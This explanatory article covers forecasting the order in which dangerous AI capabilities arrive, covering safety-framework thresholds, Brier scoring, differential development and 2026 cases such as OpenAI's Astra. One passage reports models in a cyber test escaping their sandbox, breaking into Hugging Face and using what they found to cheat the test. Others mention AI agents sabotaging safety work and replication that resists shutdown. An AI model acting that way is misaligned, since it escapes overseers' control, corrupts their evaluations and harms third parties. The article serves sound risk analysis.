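# Forecasting and scoring the order in which dangerous AI capabilities appear

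## What a forecast of capability order is

A forecast of capability order assigns probabilities to the different orders in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems might gain several dangerous abilities. For example, a forecaster might think that AI will probably be able to carry out serious cyberattacks unaided before it can help design a new biological weapon, and that both abilities will come before it can do AI research without people. The order matters because each danger calls for its own defences, which take time to build. Meteorologists have long had methods for grading forecasts once the outcome is known, but no published study appears to have applied them to the order in which AI capabilities arrive.

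### The capabilities

The abilities in question are help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, autonomous replication, persuasion and automated AI research.

Help with biological and chemical weapons means supplying knowledge or laboratory guidance that a would-be attacker lacks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Cyberattack covers finding weaknesses in software, writing code to exploit them, and carrying out an intrusion, from choosing a target to theft or damage. Autonomous replication is the ability of an AI system to copy itself and keep running, which includes acquiring resources and resisting shutdown.

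Persuasion means changing what people believe or do, possibly very many people at once. Bengio and colleagues report that text written by AI can change beliefs as effectively as text written by humans in experiments, and that real-world manipulation with AI is documented but not yet widespread. Automated AI research is the development of new AI systems by AI. It differs from the other abilities on the list because faster research could make them arrive sooner.

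### What a safety framework does with a threshold

Models improve gradually, so deciding when a capability has appeared requires a threshold. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability in one domain that a developer or evaluator treats as dangerous enough to require safeguards. Leading developers set these thresholds in safety frameworks, which are documents that describe how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Many of the commitments in these frameworks take the form "if a model reaches this level, then we will do that".

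OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets two thresholds in each of three domains. Once a model reaches the lower threshold, High, OpenAI may not release it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. The company defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. At the upper threshold, Critical, OpenAI needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

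| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole making of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Unaided, finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
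| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving each OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Automates AI research fully; one sign would be several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed |
| Autonomous replication | No threshold | No threshold |
| Persuasion | No threshold | No threshold |

The table has gaps because OpenAI sets no threshold for autonomous replication or persuasion. It treats autonomous replication as a "Research Category", meaning it is still working out how severe harm might come about and how to measure the ability. It handles persuasion outside the framework, through rules for its models, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Anyone who includes either ability in an order forecast has to define a threshold for it first.

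On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached one of these thresholds, the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and it extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, meaning a system that takes actions by itself. On 1 September, after further tests, it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. In one assessment described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended web browser and linked them into an attack that broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, the date of its *Safety overview* (2026), with the most advanced cyber functions initially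 limited to a small group of testers.

Developers can also change their thresholds. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was already rewriting its framework while it assessed Astra. The company had concluded that the document, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building. A forecaster therefore needs to copy the exact wording of each threshold into the forecast. The wording should include the level, because the answer to "Will biology or cyber come first?" may be different at High than at Critical.

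### Three questions about arrival

A capability's arrival is the first date on which an evaluator, applying a rule fixed in advance, judges that some AI system has crossed the threshold. A forecast of when a single capability will arrive gives a date or, more informatively, a probability for each of several periods. A forecast of which of two capabilities will arrive first needs only the pairwise probability, which is the probability that a named one arrives before the other. An order forecast covers the sequence in which a whole set will arrive and gives a probability for every possible order.

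Nearly correct dates can still give the wrong order. If a forecaster expects one capability in 2028 and another in 2029, but the first arrives in 2029 and the second in 2028, each date is off by only a year and the order is wrong. If the forecaster instead expects them in 2030 and 2035, and they arrive in 2027 and 2029, the dates are off by three and six years but the order is right.

An example with three capabilities shows how the questions fit together. A forecaster in April 2025, when OpenAI published the thresholds above, might want to predict the order in which OpenAI's models will reach the three Critical levels. B stands for biological and chemical, C for cybersecurity and R for AI research. Any of the three may come first and either of the remaining two may come second, so there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible orders. The probabilities below are invented.

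| Order of arrival | Probability |
|---|---|
| B, C, R | 0.25 |
| B, R, C | 0.10 |
| C, B, R | 0.35 |
| C, R, B | 0.15 |
| R, B, C | 0.05 |
| R, C, B | 0.10 |

There are also three pairs: B and C, B and R, and C and R. To get the probability that one capability comes before another, the forecaster adds up the probabilities of the orders in which it does. C comes before B in three rows, with probabilities 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10, which add up to 0.60. Similarly, B comes before R with probability 0.70, and C before R with probability 0.75. The most likely single order, C, B, R, has a probability of only 0.35, so the forecaster expects any one full order to be wrong more often than right, despite having fairly clear opinions about two of the pairs.

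Pairwise probabilities do not determine the probabilities of the full orders. One forecaster might give each of the six orders a probability of one sixth, while another gives one half to B, C, R and one half to its reverse, R, C, B. Both have a pairwise probability of 0.50 for every pair, but the second is certain that cyber will come in the middle, while the first gives that a probability of one third.

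A list of k capabilities has k! = k × (k − 1) × … × 1 possible orders. The number of pairs, k(k − 1)/2, grows far more slowly. Five capabilities have 120 orders and 10 pairs, while ten have 3,628,800 orders and 45 pairs. Few people could give a considered probability to each of 120 orders, so for longer lists a forecaster has to build the forecast from simpler judgements.

Events since April 2025 have partly settled the example. OpenAI described Astra as the first model it had designated Critical, and the domain was cybersecurity. That rules out the four orders that do not start with C. The imaginary forecaster had given the remaining two orders probabilities of 0.35 and 0.15. Dividing each by their sum, 0.50, gives an updated probability of 0.70 that biology comes next and 0.30 that AI research does.

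### Forecast verification

In meteorology, forecast verification means comparing forecasts with what happened to see how good they were. *Forecast verification*, an online guide by meteorologists, lists three main reasons for doing it: to see whether forecasts are getting better, to find out what forecasters are doing wrong, and to compare one forecasting system with another. Weather suits this practice well because a weather service issues forecasts every day and learns the outcomes within hours or days, and rival systems can forecast the same days at the same places. A forecaster of AI capabilities, by contrast, may wait years to see a single sequence of capabilities appear.

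The guide works through an invented year of daily rain forecasts. Rain fell on 105 of the 365 days. The forecasters predicted 82 of those rainy days and missed 23. They also correctly predicted 222 dry days and raised 38 false alarms. They were right on 304 days, or 83 per cent. This is less impressive than it sounds, because somebody who predicted "no rain" every day would have been right on 260 days, or 71 per cent.

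For this reason, meteorologists compare a forecast with a simple reference forecast that takes no expertise, such as random chance, the assumption that conditions will stay the same, or the long-run frequency of the event. They call the improvement over the reference "skill". A forecast of AI capabilities needs the same comparison, although events that happen only once have no long-run frequency.

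A forecast can also be accurate without being useful. A prediction of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is nearly always right but helps almost nobody. An order forecast can be just as unhelpful if it compares a capability that is weeks away with one that everybody considers remote.

Verifying a forecast also requires a record of what happened. Weather services usually ignore the errors in their rain gauges and thermometers, which is reasonable when those errors are much smaller than the errors in the forecasts. The record for AI capabilities is less certain. OpenAI first said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, then concluded 25 days later that the model had reached it. If another capability had appeared in between, the order would have depended on which date counted.

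### The Brier score and proper scoring rules

Rain forecasts often come as probabilities, and so do order forecasts. A 60 per cent chance of rain is neither right nor wrong on any one day, so counting correct forecasts will not do. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures instead how far the stated probability was from the outcome. For one yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²

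where p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is the best possible score and 1 the worst.

The forecaster in the example gave a probability of 0.60 that C would come before B. C did come first, so the score is (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16. A forecast of 0.90 would have scored 0.01, and a forecast of 0.50 would have scored 0.25. If B had come first, the same three forecasts would have scored 0.36, 0.81 and 0.25. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. One result is weak evidence of who forecasts better, since a forecaster who said 0.90 may have been lucky. People usually average the scores over many questions for this reason.

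Squaring also removes the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a probability of 0.70 and wonders what number to state. A statement of p will score (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not, so the score to expect is

0.70 × (1 − p)² + 0.30 × p² = (p − 0.70)² + 0.21

The forecaster cannot change the 0.21, and the rest of the expression is zero only when p is 0.70. Stating 0.90 would raise the expected score to 0.25, and stating 1 would raise it to 0.30. By the same algebra, the expected score for any belief q is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q.

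A proper scoring rule is a score under which forecasters do best on average by stating the probabilities they believe. It is strictly proper if no other statement does as well, and the Brier score meets that stricter condition. Many reasonable-looking scores are not proper, such as the absolute difference between p and the outcome. Under that score, a forecaster who believes 0.70 would expect a score of 0.42 for saying so and a better score of 0.30 for claiming certainty. A competition that used it would encourage overconfident forecasts, and readers could not recover what the forecasters thought.

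However, the protection applies only to average scores. A forecaster who cares only about finishing first among many rivals on one question may still gain by exaggerating, because an extreme forecast that comes true beats every moderate one.

### Weather scores that could fit a sequence

An order of five capabilities is much more complex than a single yes-or-no question. Weather science has no single method called "sequence verification" to adopt, but it does have scores for several problems that resemble parts of this one. Scores for ordered categories, such as cold, normal and warm, could grade a forecast of whether a capability comes first, second or third. Measures of timing could grade the dates, and rank comparisons could show how closely a predicted order matched the real one. Scores for several variables at once, such as temperature and wind, could treat the arrival dates of all the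 capabilities as one joint outcome.

Forecasters can often turn one type of forecast into another by rearranging it or sorting it into categories, as *Forecast verification* points out. The six probabilities in the example, for instance, already gave three yes-or-no forecasts, one for each pair of capabilities. Adding them up by cyber's position also gives a forecast of its place in the sequence, with probabilities of 0.50 for first, 0.35 for second and 0.15 for third.

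## How the order of arrival changes what can be done about the risks

The order in which technologies arrive can affect how much harm they do, even if the same technologies arrive in the end. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg points out that vaccines could have come before long-range sea voyages, and argues that they would then have prevented the huge epidemics that followed the arrival of Europeans in the Americas.

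The AI capabilities that arrive first can affect both the dangers that follow and people's ability to respond to them. AI that finds flaws in software can help defenders fix them. Hacking ability can also make a later danger possible, because an AI system has to break into other people's computers before it can copy itself onto them. A frightening early capability may prompt governments to prepare for the next one. Early mass persuasion could instead weaken the institutions that have to respond, by making it harder for people to agree on what is happening. Automated AI research could make every later capability arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare.

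### Differential technological development

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that people probably cannot prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, but they can affect how fast different technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they appear. He proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies, and called this "differential technological development". In biotechnology, this would mean developing vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors early, and delaying biological weapons as long as possible.

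Bostrom also applied the idea to two dangerous technologies: superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and advanced nanotechnology, meaning machines that can build almost anything atom by atom. He preferred superintelligence to come first because it could quickly design defences against self-copying nanomachines, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. This argument only works if the superintelligence is safe enough to help. Sandberg expects disaster if powerful AI arrives before a method of making it safe, so the safety method has to come before either technology.

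In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) say the approach requires people to be able to anticipate what a technology will do and change its timing. They find that both are sometimes possible. Sandberg thinks the approach works best for simple protective technologies that act directly on a problem, and less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict. This is a serious limitation for AI. Training a model to write better code, for example, tends to make it better at hacking too, so a developer cannot easily postpone the hacking ability while improving the coding.

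Speeding up a defence is often easier than delaying a danger. A single willing funder can pay for a defence, whereas a delay requires the agreement of everyone who could build the dangerous technology. Sandberg gives the example of the US National Security Agency, Google and others, which are working on encryption that can withstand quantum computers and want it in place before those computers can break existing codes.

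People may want a dangerous technology to come later for different reasons, which call for different actions. Take cheap desktop machines that print DNA. Someone concerned about *ordering* wants software that screens out dangerous sequences to exist before the printers do. If the software is ready, it makes little difference whether the printers come in five years or fifty. Someone concerned about *gradualness* wants the printers to improve in small steps, so that problems show up while they are still manageable. *Distance from now* is a broader concern, because a later date leaves more time for laws, norms and kinds of safety work that nobody has thought of yet. A forecast of order helps most with the first concern, because the main question there is whether the screening is likely to be ready before the printers.

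### Cyberattack and biological weapons

Events in 2026 give some idea of what happens when a serious cyber capability arrives early. AI's ability to find and exploit software flaws led to a rush to patch them before criminals could use them, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026). On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that gave US agencies 30 days to prioritize the defence of government systems and to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches.

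The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, had begun to collect and rank flaws by the time the White House published *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026). The National CIO Review's *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ to Coordinate AI Cybersecurity Defenses* reports that officials confirmed the clearinghouse would use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to find more flaws. The same capability thus served as both a warning and a tool for defence.

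But the warning mainly led to preparations against the same kind of danger. Trump's order created a category of "covered frontier models", which agencies must define by testing cyber capabilities. Developers may show these models to the government before release. A model that is excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking could fall outside the category. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

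Preparations in biology moved more slowly. In 2023, the US health department published a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA. An update was due in August 2025 but was still unfinished a year later, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Contributors to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warn that if civilian agencies cannot handle a future crisis, intelligence agencies or the military might take over, or governments might resort to heavy-handed restrictions.

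If help with biological weapons came first, governments would not have had even this much practice. Vaccines and drugs usually take much longer to make and distribute than software patches, and the first unmistakable warning could be an epidemic. Bostrom argues that people cannot wait for a visible demonstration of the very worst risks, because it might wipe them out. An early biological capability could also help researchers develop tests and vaccines. Even so, it looks safer for cyber capabilities to come first, provided that governments use the time to prepare for biological risks as well.

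Dangerous AI capabilities may appear in a different order from the harms they enable. CSIS explains this with a metaphor of ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a particular actor, such as a criminal gang, becomes able to cause a particular harm. The actor's ladder consists of the skills, money, materials and access it already has, and AI can add missing rungs. AI can supply most of the rungs for a cyberattack, because the whole operation happens on computers, but someone who wants to make a biological weapon still needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill.

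Two studies that CSIS describes show how large the gap between planning and laboratory work can be. In one, non-experts using an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. In the other, 153 people worked in a laboratory, and access to AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a multi-stage task. The laboratory study used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about models from late 2026.

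The distance is shorter for experts. CSIS also reports that in August 2026 researchers used AI to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. The team had specially trained models, laboratory equipment and long experience, which a novice would not have.

AI could therefore cross a biological threshold first and still do its first serious damage through hacking. To know which defence is more urgent, planners need to estimate the delay between ability and harm in each domain, as well as the order in which the abilities arrive.

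### Replication and persuasion

An incident in July 2026 showed how hacking skill could help an AI system replicate. OpenAI disclosed that models taking an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated test environment and reached the internet. They broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. CSIS recounts that the models exploited a previously unknown flaw, gave themselves more privileges and moved from one system to another. An AI system would need much the same skills to spread copies of itself to other people's computers.

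Defenders can use those skills too. The philosopher Carlsmith suggests in *AI for AI safety* that AI could strengthen computer security around the world, which would make it harder for a rogue system to escape or take over other machines. CSIS reports that AI systems have already found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches in a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. An early cyber capability may therefore make replication more or less dangerous, depending on how much software people have repaired by the time replication arrives.

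If replication came before mass persuasion, engineers would have a difficult technical problem, but governments and the public could still find out what had happened and agree on a response. They could also shut the system down more easily if it needed a lot of hardware. *The Dangers of AGI* says that AI is easy to switch off if it relies on massive data centres but uncontainable if it runs on a laptop. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Toner writes that once somebody has reached a given level of performance, the cost of reproducing it falls dramatically. The ability to replicate could therefore appear first in a very large model and later in much smaller ones, so it may be better to meet it early.

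If mass persuasion comes first, a replicating system could appear in a society that is already struggling to agree on facts. The system might also persuade people to give it money or computing power. But earlier trouble with persuasion would give people a reason to build defences, such as the tools that Carlsmith proposes for detecting and blocking manipulation. The damage might also come slowly. CSIS notes that propaganda needs an audience and access to platforms before it has much political influence, and AI does not automatically provide either. It seems somewhat better for replication to come first, but mainly if the replicating systems are still too large to hide.

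Early AI could damage institutions through economic change as well as persuasion. *The Order of AI Risks Matters* (2023), a short commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, argues that AI does not need to surpass human level to begin "steamrolling existing institutions". Since society will need those institutions to manage later risks, the commentary concludes that if people mishandle superintelligence, it will probably be because they first failed to adapt to weaker AI.

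The paper offers little evidence for its most dramatic prediction, that AI will compress 5,000 years of economic history into a couple of months. The argument about order doesn't depend on that prediction, and holds as long as weaker AI seriously damages governments, courts or the press before stronger AI arrives.

### AI research and safety research

AI could automate the research that makes models more capable before or after it automates the research that makes them safe. Suppose it speeds up capability research tenfold but doesn't speed up safety research until two years later. In those two years, models would improve as much as they otherwise would in twenty, while knowledge of how to control them advanced at its old pace. If safety research sped up first, researchers might solve major safety problems before they urgently needed the solutions.

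Carlsmith describes a race between two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI helps people build more capable AI, which helps them build the next generation faster. In the safety loop, AI that people can already use safely helps them evaluate, control and defend against more capable AI. The safety loop has to keep up with the capability loop or help people slow it down.

Capability research will probably speed up before safety research does, partly because its results are easier to check. An engineer who makes training cheaper can measure the saving, while it is hard to tell whether a new theory of AI motivation is correct. Much of capability research is engineering, which AI does well, and companies have a financial interest in automating it. Safety research may also be hindered by the AI misbehavior it is trying to prevent. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025)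 warns that AI agents might sabotage safety efforts.

The need for computing power, however, could slow capability research more than some safety research. Experiments on training large models need enormous amounts of it, so thousands of extra AI researchers might spend much of their time waiting for machines. Theoretical safety work needs very little. Some other safety work, such as building tests for dangerous capabilities, is close to ordinary engineering and might speed up early. Overall, capability research still seems more likely to accelerate first, but this is a judgement based on the nature of the work, not a measurement.

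Developers could deliberately change the order, for instance by letting safety researchers use each new model for a month before anyone uses it to improve capabilities, or by reserving a share of computing power for safety. Carlsmith adds that the best time to slow down is in a "sweet spot", when AI is capable enough to help greatly with safety but cannot yet disempower humanity. An earlier pause gains less because AI can contribute less to safety research. But Carlsmith is unsure whether such a period will exist or how long it would last, and accepts that people are right to distrust a plan to race ahead and slow down at the last moment.

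Others reject this approach because they think AI will be unhelpful or unsafe for such work until people make radical progress on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. If they are right, people have to make the early safety progress themselves, before AI becomes much more capable.

Automated capability research also affects the time between the other capabilities. If it arrives early, cyberattack, persuasion and help with biological weapons might follow within months of one another. If it arrives late, people will have had longer to study each of the others separately, but AI will also have had longer to improve at hacking and persuasion.

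### Forethought's case for changing the order

*The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, applies this kind of reasoning to AI's effects on society as a whole. It describes three hypothetical paths to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

| Path | What happens first | What to prioritize now |
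|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | AI has modest effects until a breakthrough in automated AI research quickly produces superintelligence | Prepare to automate safety research, and perhaps to coordinate a slowdown |
| Turbocharged economy | AI agents speed up growth and research, and many people lose their jobs | Create legal and technical rules for AI agents, and preserve a balance of power |
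| Epistemics first | AI changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate | Plan for more ambitious cooperation, and guard against AI that misleads its users |

A plan that suits one path may fail on another. On the silent path, AGI arrives in a world much like today's, so plans can rely on existing institutions. On the turbocharged-economy path, different groups may hold power by the time AGI arrives, and governments may be struggling to keep up with industry. On the epistemics-first path, people may understand their situation much better than they do now, or they may depend on systems that manipulate them.

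One objection is that AGI matters most, so people should focus on it and ignore whatever comes earlier. Forethought replies that this is a bet on the silent path. The bet makes sense if AGI will come too quickly for other changes to happen first, or if people today can do an unusual amount of good on that path because few others would be paying attention. Forethought doubts the first condition because existing AI already seems close to causing large changes and technology rarely advances in great jumps. It doubts the second because it thinks people are often poorly placed in practice to help on the silent path. Forethought considers a focus on that path less well supported than its popularity suggests, though not clearly wrong.

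The creation of Gold Eagle seven months later supports part of this reply, because AI had changed how a government organised its cyber defence well before any intelligence explosion. It is weaker evidence about society as a whole.

Forethought also argues that the order "might be pretty malleable", since funders could invest more in some applications than in others, and governments and companies could adopt some sooner. Forethought would like to see early development of tools that help people reason and coordinate, because they would help with most later problems. *Which questions can’t we punt?*, a follow-up essay by some of the same people, describes the ordering of early impacts as potentially one of the largest levers available. It recommends leaving many later problems to future researchers, who will have far more AI help. But the essay acknowledges that if AI becomes good at strategic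 research relatively late, people will have to face a great deal without that help.

The case for changing the order is stronger for these beneficial applications than for dangerous capabilities. A funder can pay for a better forecasting tool without asking permission. Delaying AI's hacking ability would require rival companies to hold back a skill that improves along with programming ability, which is one of the main things they sell.

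### Which defence to build first

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how an order forecast could affect a decision. Suppose planners can protect only one domain, cyber or biology, before the first capability arrives, and will have time to protect the other before the second arrives. Being unprepared for cyber would cause 1 unit of harm, and being unprepared for biology would cause 4.

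| | Cyber arrives first | Biology arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| Protect cyber first | 0 | 4 |
| Protect biology first | 1 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that cyber arrives first. Protecting cyber first has an expected cost of 4 × (1 − p), and protecting biology first has an expected cost of p. Protecting cyber first is better only if

4 × (1 − p) < p, which means p > 0.8

The imaginary forecaster in the previous section set p at 0.60, which gives an expected loss of 1.6 for protecting cyber first and 0.6 for protecting biology first. The planners should therefore start with biology, even though cyber will probably arrive first. Raising the forecast from 0.60 to 0.75 would not change their choice, but raising it from 0.75 to 0.85 would. If they knew the order for certain, they would always choose correctly and lose nothing, so that knowledge would be worth up to 0.6 units to them.

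The calculation assumes a comfortable gap between the two arrivals, and a shorter gap can change the answer completely. Suppose each defence takes 12 months to build, and planners have to build one after the other. The first capability arrives just as they finish the first defence. Each month without protection costs 1 unit for cyber and 4 for biology. If cyber arrives first and biology follows g months later, where g is no more than 12, the costs are

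- protect cyber first: 4 × (12 − g), because biology is unprotected until the second defence is ready
- protect biology first: 12, because cyber is unprotected for a year

If the gap is 12 months, protecting cyber first leads to no loss and is clearly better. If the gap is 3 months, it leads to a loss of 36 units, three times the loss from protecting biology first. The losses are equal at 9 months, and for any shorter gap protecting biology first is better, even if planners are certain that cyber will arrive first.

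The gaps between the arrival of dangerous capabilities may well be short, because all of them depend partly on general ability, and a model that becomes good enough for one may soon be good enough for the others. In that case the order is of little use to planners, and they should start with whichever danger is worst or takes longest to prepare for. According to CSIS, though, progress is uneven because developers can train models more easily on skills that are quick to check, such as coding. That is a reason to expect larger gaps, at least between cyber and biology. Planners therefore need a forecast of the gaps as well as the order.

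Preparing for these risks also requires knowing how long each capability will take to spread. In an interview on the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, Helen Toner calls the time between the first demonstration of an AI capability and when it becomes widely accessible the "adaptation buffer". A capability that arrives first but stays expensive for two years may leave more time to prepare than one that arrives later and becomes cheap within months.

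Some preparations are useful whichever dangerous capability arrives first. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* favours resilience (spreading defences across society) over relying on a single barrier, such as keeping advanced models from people who would misuse them. Hospitals that can keep working through an emergency, for example, would help in both a cyberattack and an epidemic. Forecasting the order is most useful for defences that protect against only one danger and take a long time to build, such as vaccine stockpiles.

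## When a capability counts as arrived, and the order so far

To grade a forecast of order, someone must first establish what the order was. Most of the evidence comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models to describe their abilities and safeguards. These do not always give one clear date. A company may suspect that a model has crossed a threshold, add safeguards as a precaution, confirm the crossing weeks later and then release the model. A forecaster needs to decide in advance which of these events counts as arrival, whose judgement to accept, and whether to include models that are never released.

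### Choosing a rule

Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons are fairly close, though two companies' thresholds for the same danger can be far apart. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two levels. A model at the lower level, CB-1, can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known type of weapon. A model at the upper level, CB-2, can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new one. These levels roughly correspond to OpenAI's High and Critical.

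The thresholds for AI research are much further apart. OpenAI's High level requires a model to help each researcher about as much as a good engineering assistant would. Anthropic's threshold requires either models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, for which the company's indicator is a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Models could reach OpenAI's threshold years before Anthropic's, so "AI research before biology" might come true at one company and not at the other. Developers have begun to narrow such differences in cybersecurity. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes an emerging consensus on core cyber thresholds among the industry group's member companies.

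Developers usually judge their own models, and outsiders may want stronger evidence. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It relied instead on its own later tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed Anthropic's decision about CB-2 in Mythos 5.1, has urged Anthropic to commission independent risk assessments. A forecaster could require an outside judge to confirm every arrival, but outsiders often get little time with a model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, could not complete all its planned tests of OpenAI's Astra before release.

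Counting only released models would miss some of the most capable systems, although it would be simple because release dates are public. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic staff use heavily for coding and other work, but that the company does not intend to release. Counting unreleased models matters most for automated AI research, because a model can speed up research inside a company without outsiders having access to it. Release matters more for help with biological weapons, because a novice cannot use a model that stays inside the company. The safest course is to count unreleased models and record release dates separately, but forecasters then depend on what companies disclose. For instance, Anthropic's August report covered its models only up to 15 July.

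Finally, a developer may treat a threshold as crossed because it cannot show otherwise. This makes sense as a safety policy, since waiting for proof could mean releasing a dangerous model, but it makes the capability's arrival harder to date. Anthropic says it has "conservatively treated" several models as having CB-1 capabilities, while acknowledging that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes that threshold. A rule that accepts precautionary decisions will date an arrival earlier than one that requires a demonstration, sometimes by more than a year.

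### The Astra determination

A single arrival can have several dates, as OpenAI's decision about Astra shows. The earliest is 6 August 2026, the night before OpenAI's first announcement, when it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level.

| Rule for arrival | Date for Critical cyber capability |
|---|---|
| OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out the level | 6 August 2026 |
| OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out the level | 7 August 2026 |
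| OpenAI announces that the model meets the level | 1 September 2026 |
| OpenAI releases the model | 3 September 2026 |
| The outside tester Irregular sees a successful attack on a fully hardened target | Not in its tests before release |

The last row comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the company's own tests and those of Irregular, a security company. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra compromised a web browser in 29 hours, but the experts then found that the browser version tested lacked some of the public release's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to compromise the official release. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

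Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two sets of tests may have used different time limits or definitions of "hardened".

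The wording of the threshold also leaves room for judgement. One way to meet it is to develop working attacks, without human help, on "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI describes two such successes in its expert-led tests, against the browser and the operating system, and whether two systems can represent many is debatable. OpenAI's conclusion seems reasonable given these successes and the range of flaws that Irregular found, but a stricter judge could have waited for more evidence.

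A few weeks can reverse the order of two capabilities that arrive close together, but they make no difference to the place of one that arrives long before or after all the others. Suppose another model had been approaching the Critical level in biology at the same time, with the invented dates below.

| Rule | Cyber | Biology (invented) | First to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer cannot rule it out | 7 August | 20 August | Cyber |
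| Developer judges it met | 1 September | 25 August | Biology |
| Developer releases the model | 3 September | 10 September | Cyber |

Three forecasters could agree on every fact in this table and still disagree about which capability came first. The reversal happens because confirmation took 25 days for cyber and only 5 for biology. If cyber leads by g days under the first rule, and confirmation takes L₁ days for cyber and L₂ days for biology, then under the second rule cyber leads by

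g + L₂ − L₁

which here is 13 + 5 − 25 = −7, a lead of seven days for biology. The order reverses whenever the difference between the two delays is larger than the original lead. Nobody knows these delays in advance, so a forecaster should either choose one rule and keep to it or agree beforehand to treat very close arrivals as a tie, which needs its own method of scoring.

### How testing affects the date

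An arrival date also depends on elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability in a test. Weak elicitation can make a capability seem to arrive later than it did. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, because more time, better prompts or further training might reveal abilities its testers missed.

Safety training complicates this further. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge that people rarely write down. The company's indicative threshold is 80 per cent, based on the most common expert answers. Astra scored 63 per cent but refused to answer many questions. When OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers, to get a cautious upper estimate, the score rose to 90 per cent, above the threshold.

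Familiar test material can instead make a model look more capable than it is. Astra scored 100 per cent on a benchmark of 41 known software flaws, but OpenAI thought the model might have seen relevant information in its training data. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI then built a second test from flaws made public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor on this test, which is stronger evidence of improvement than the perfect score.

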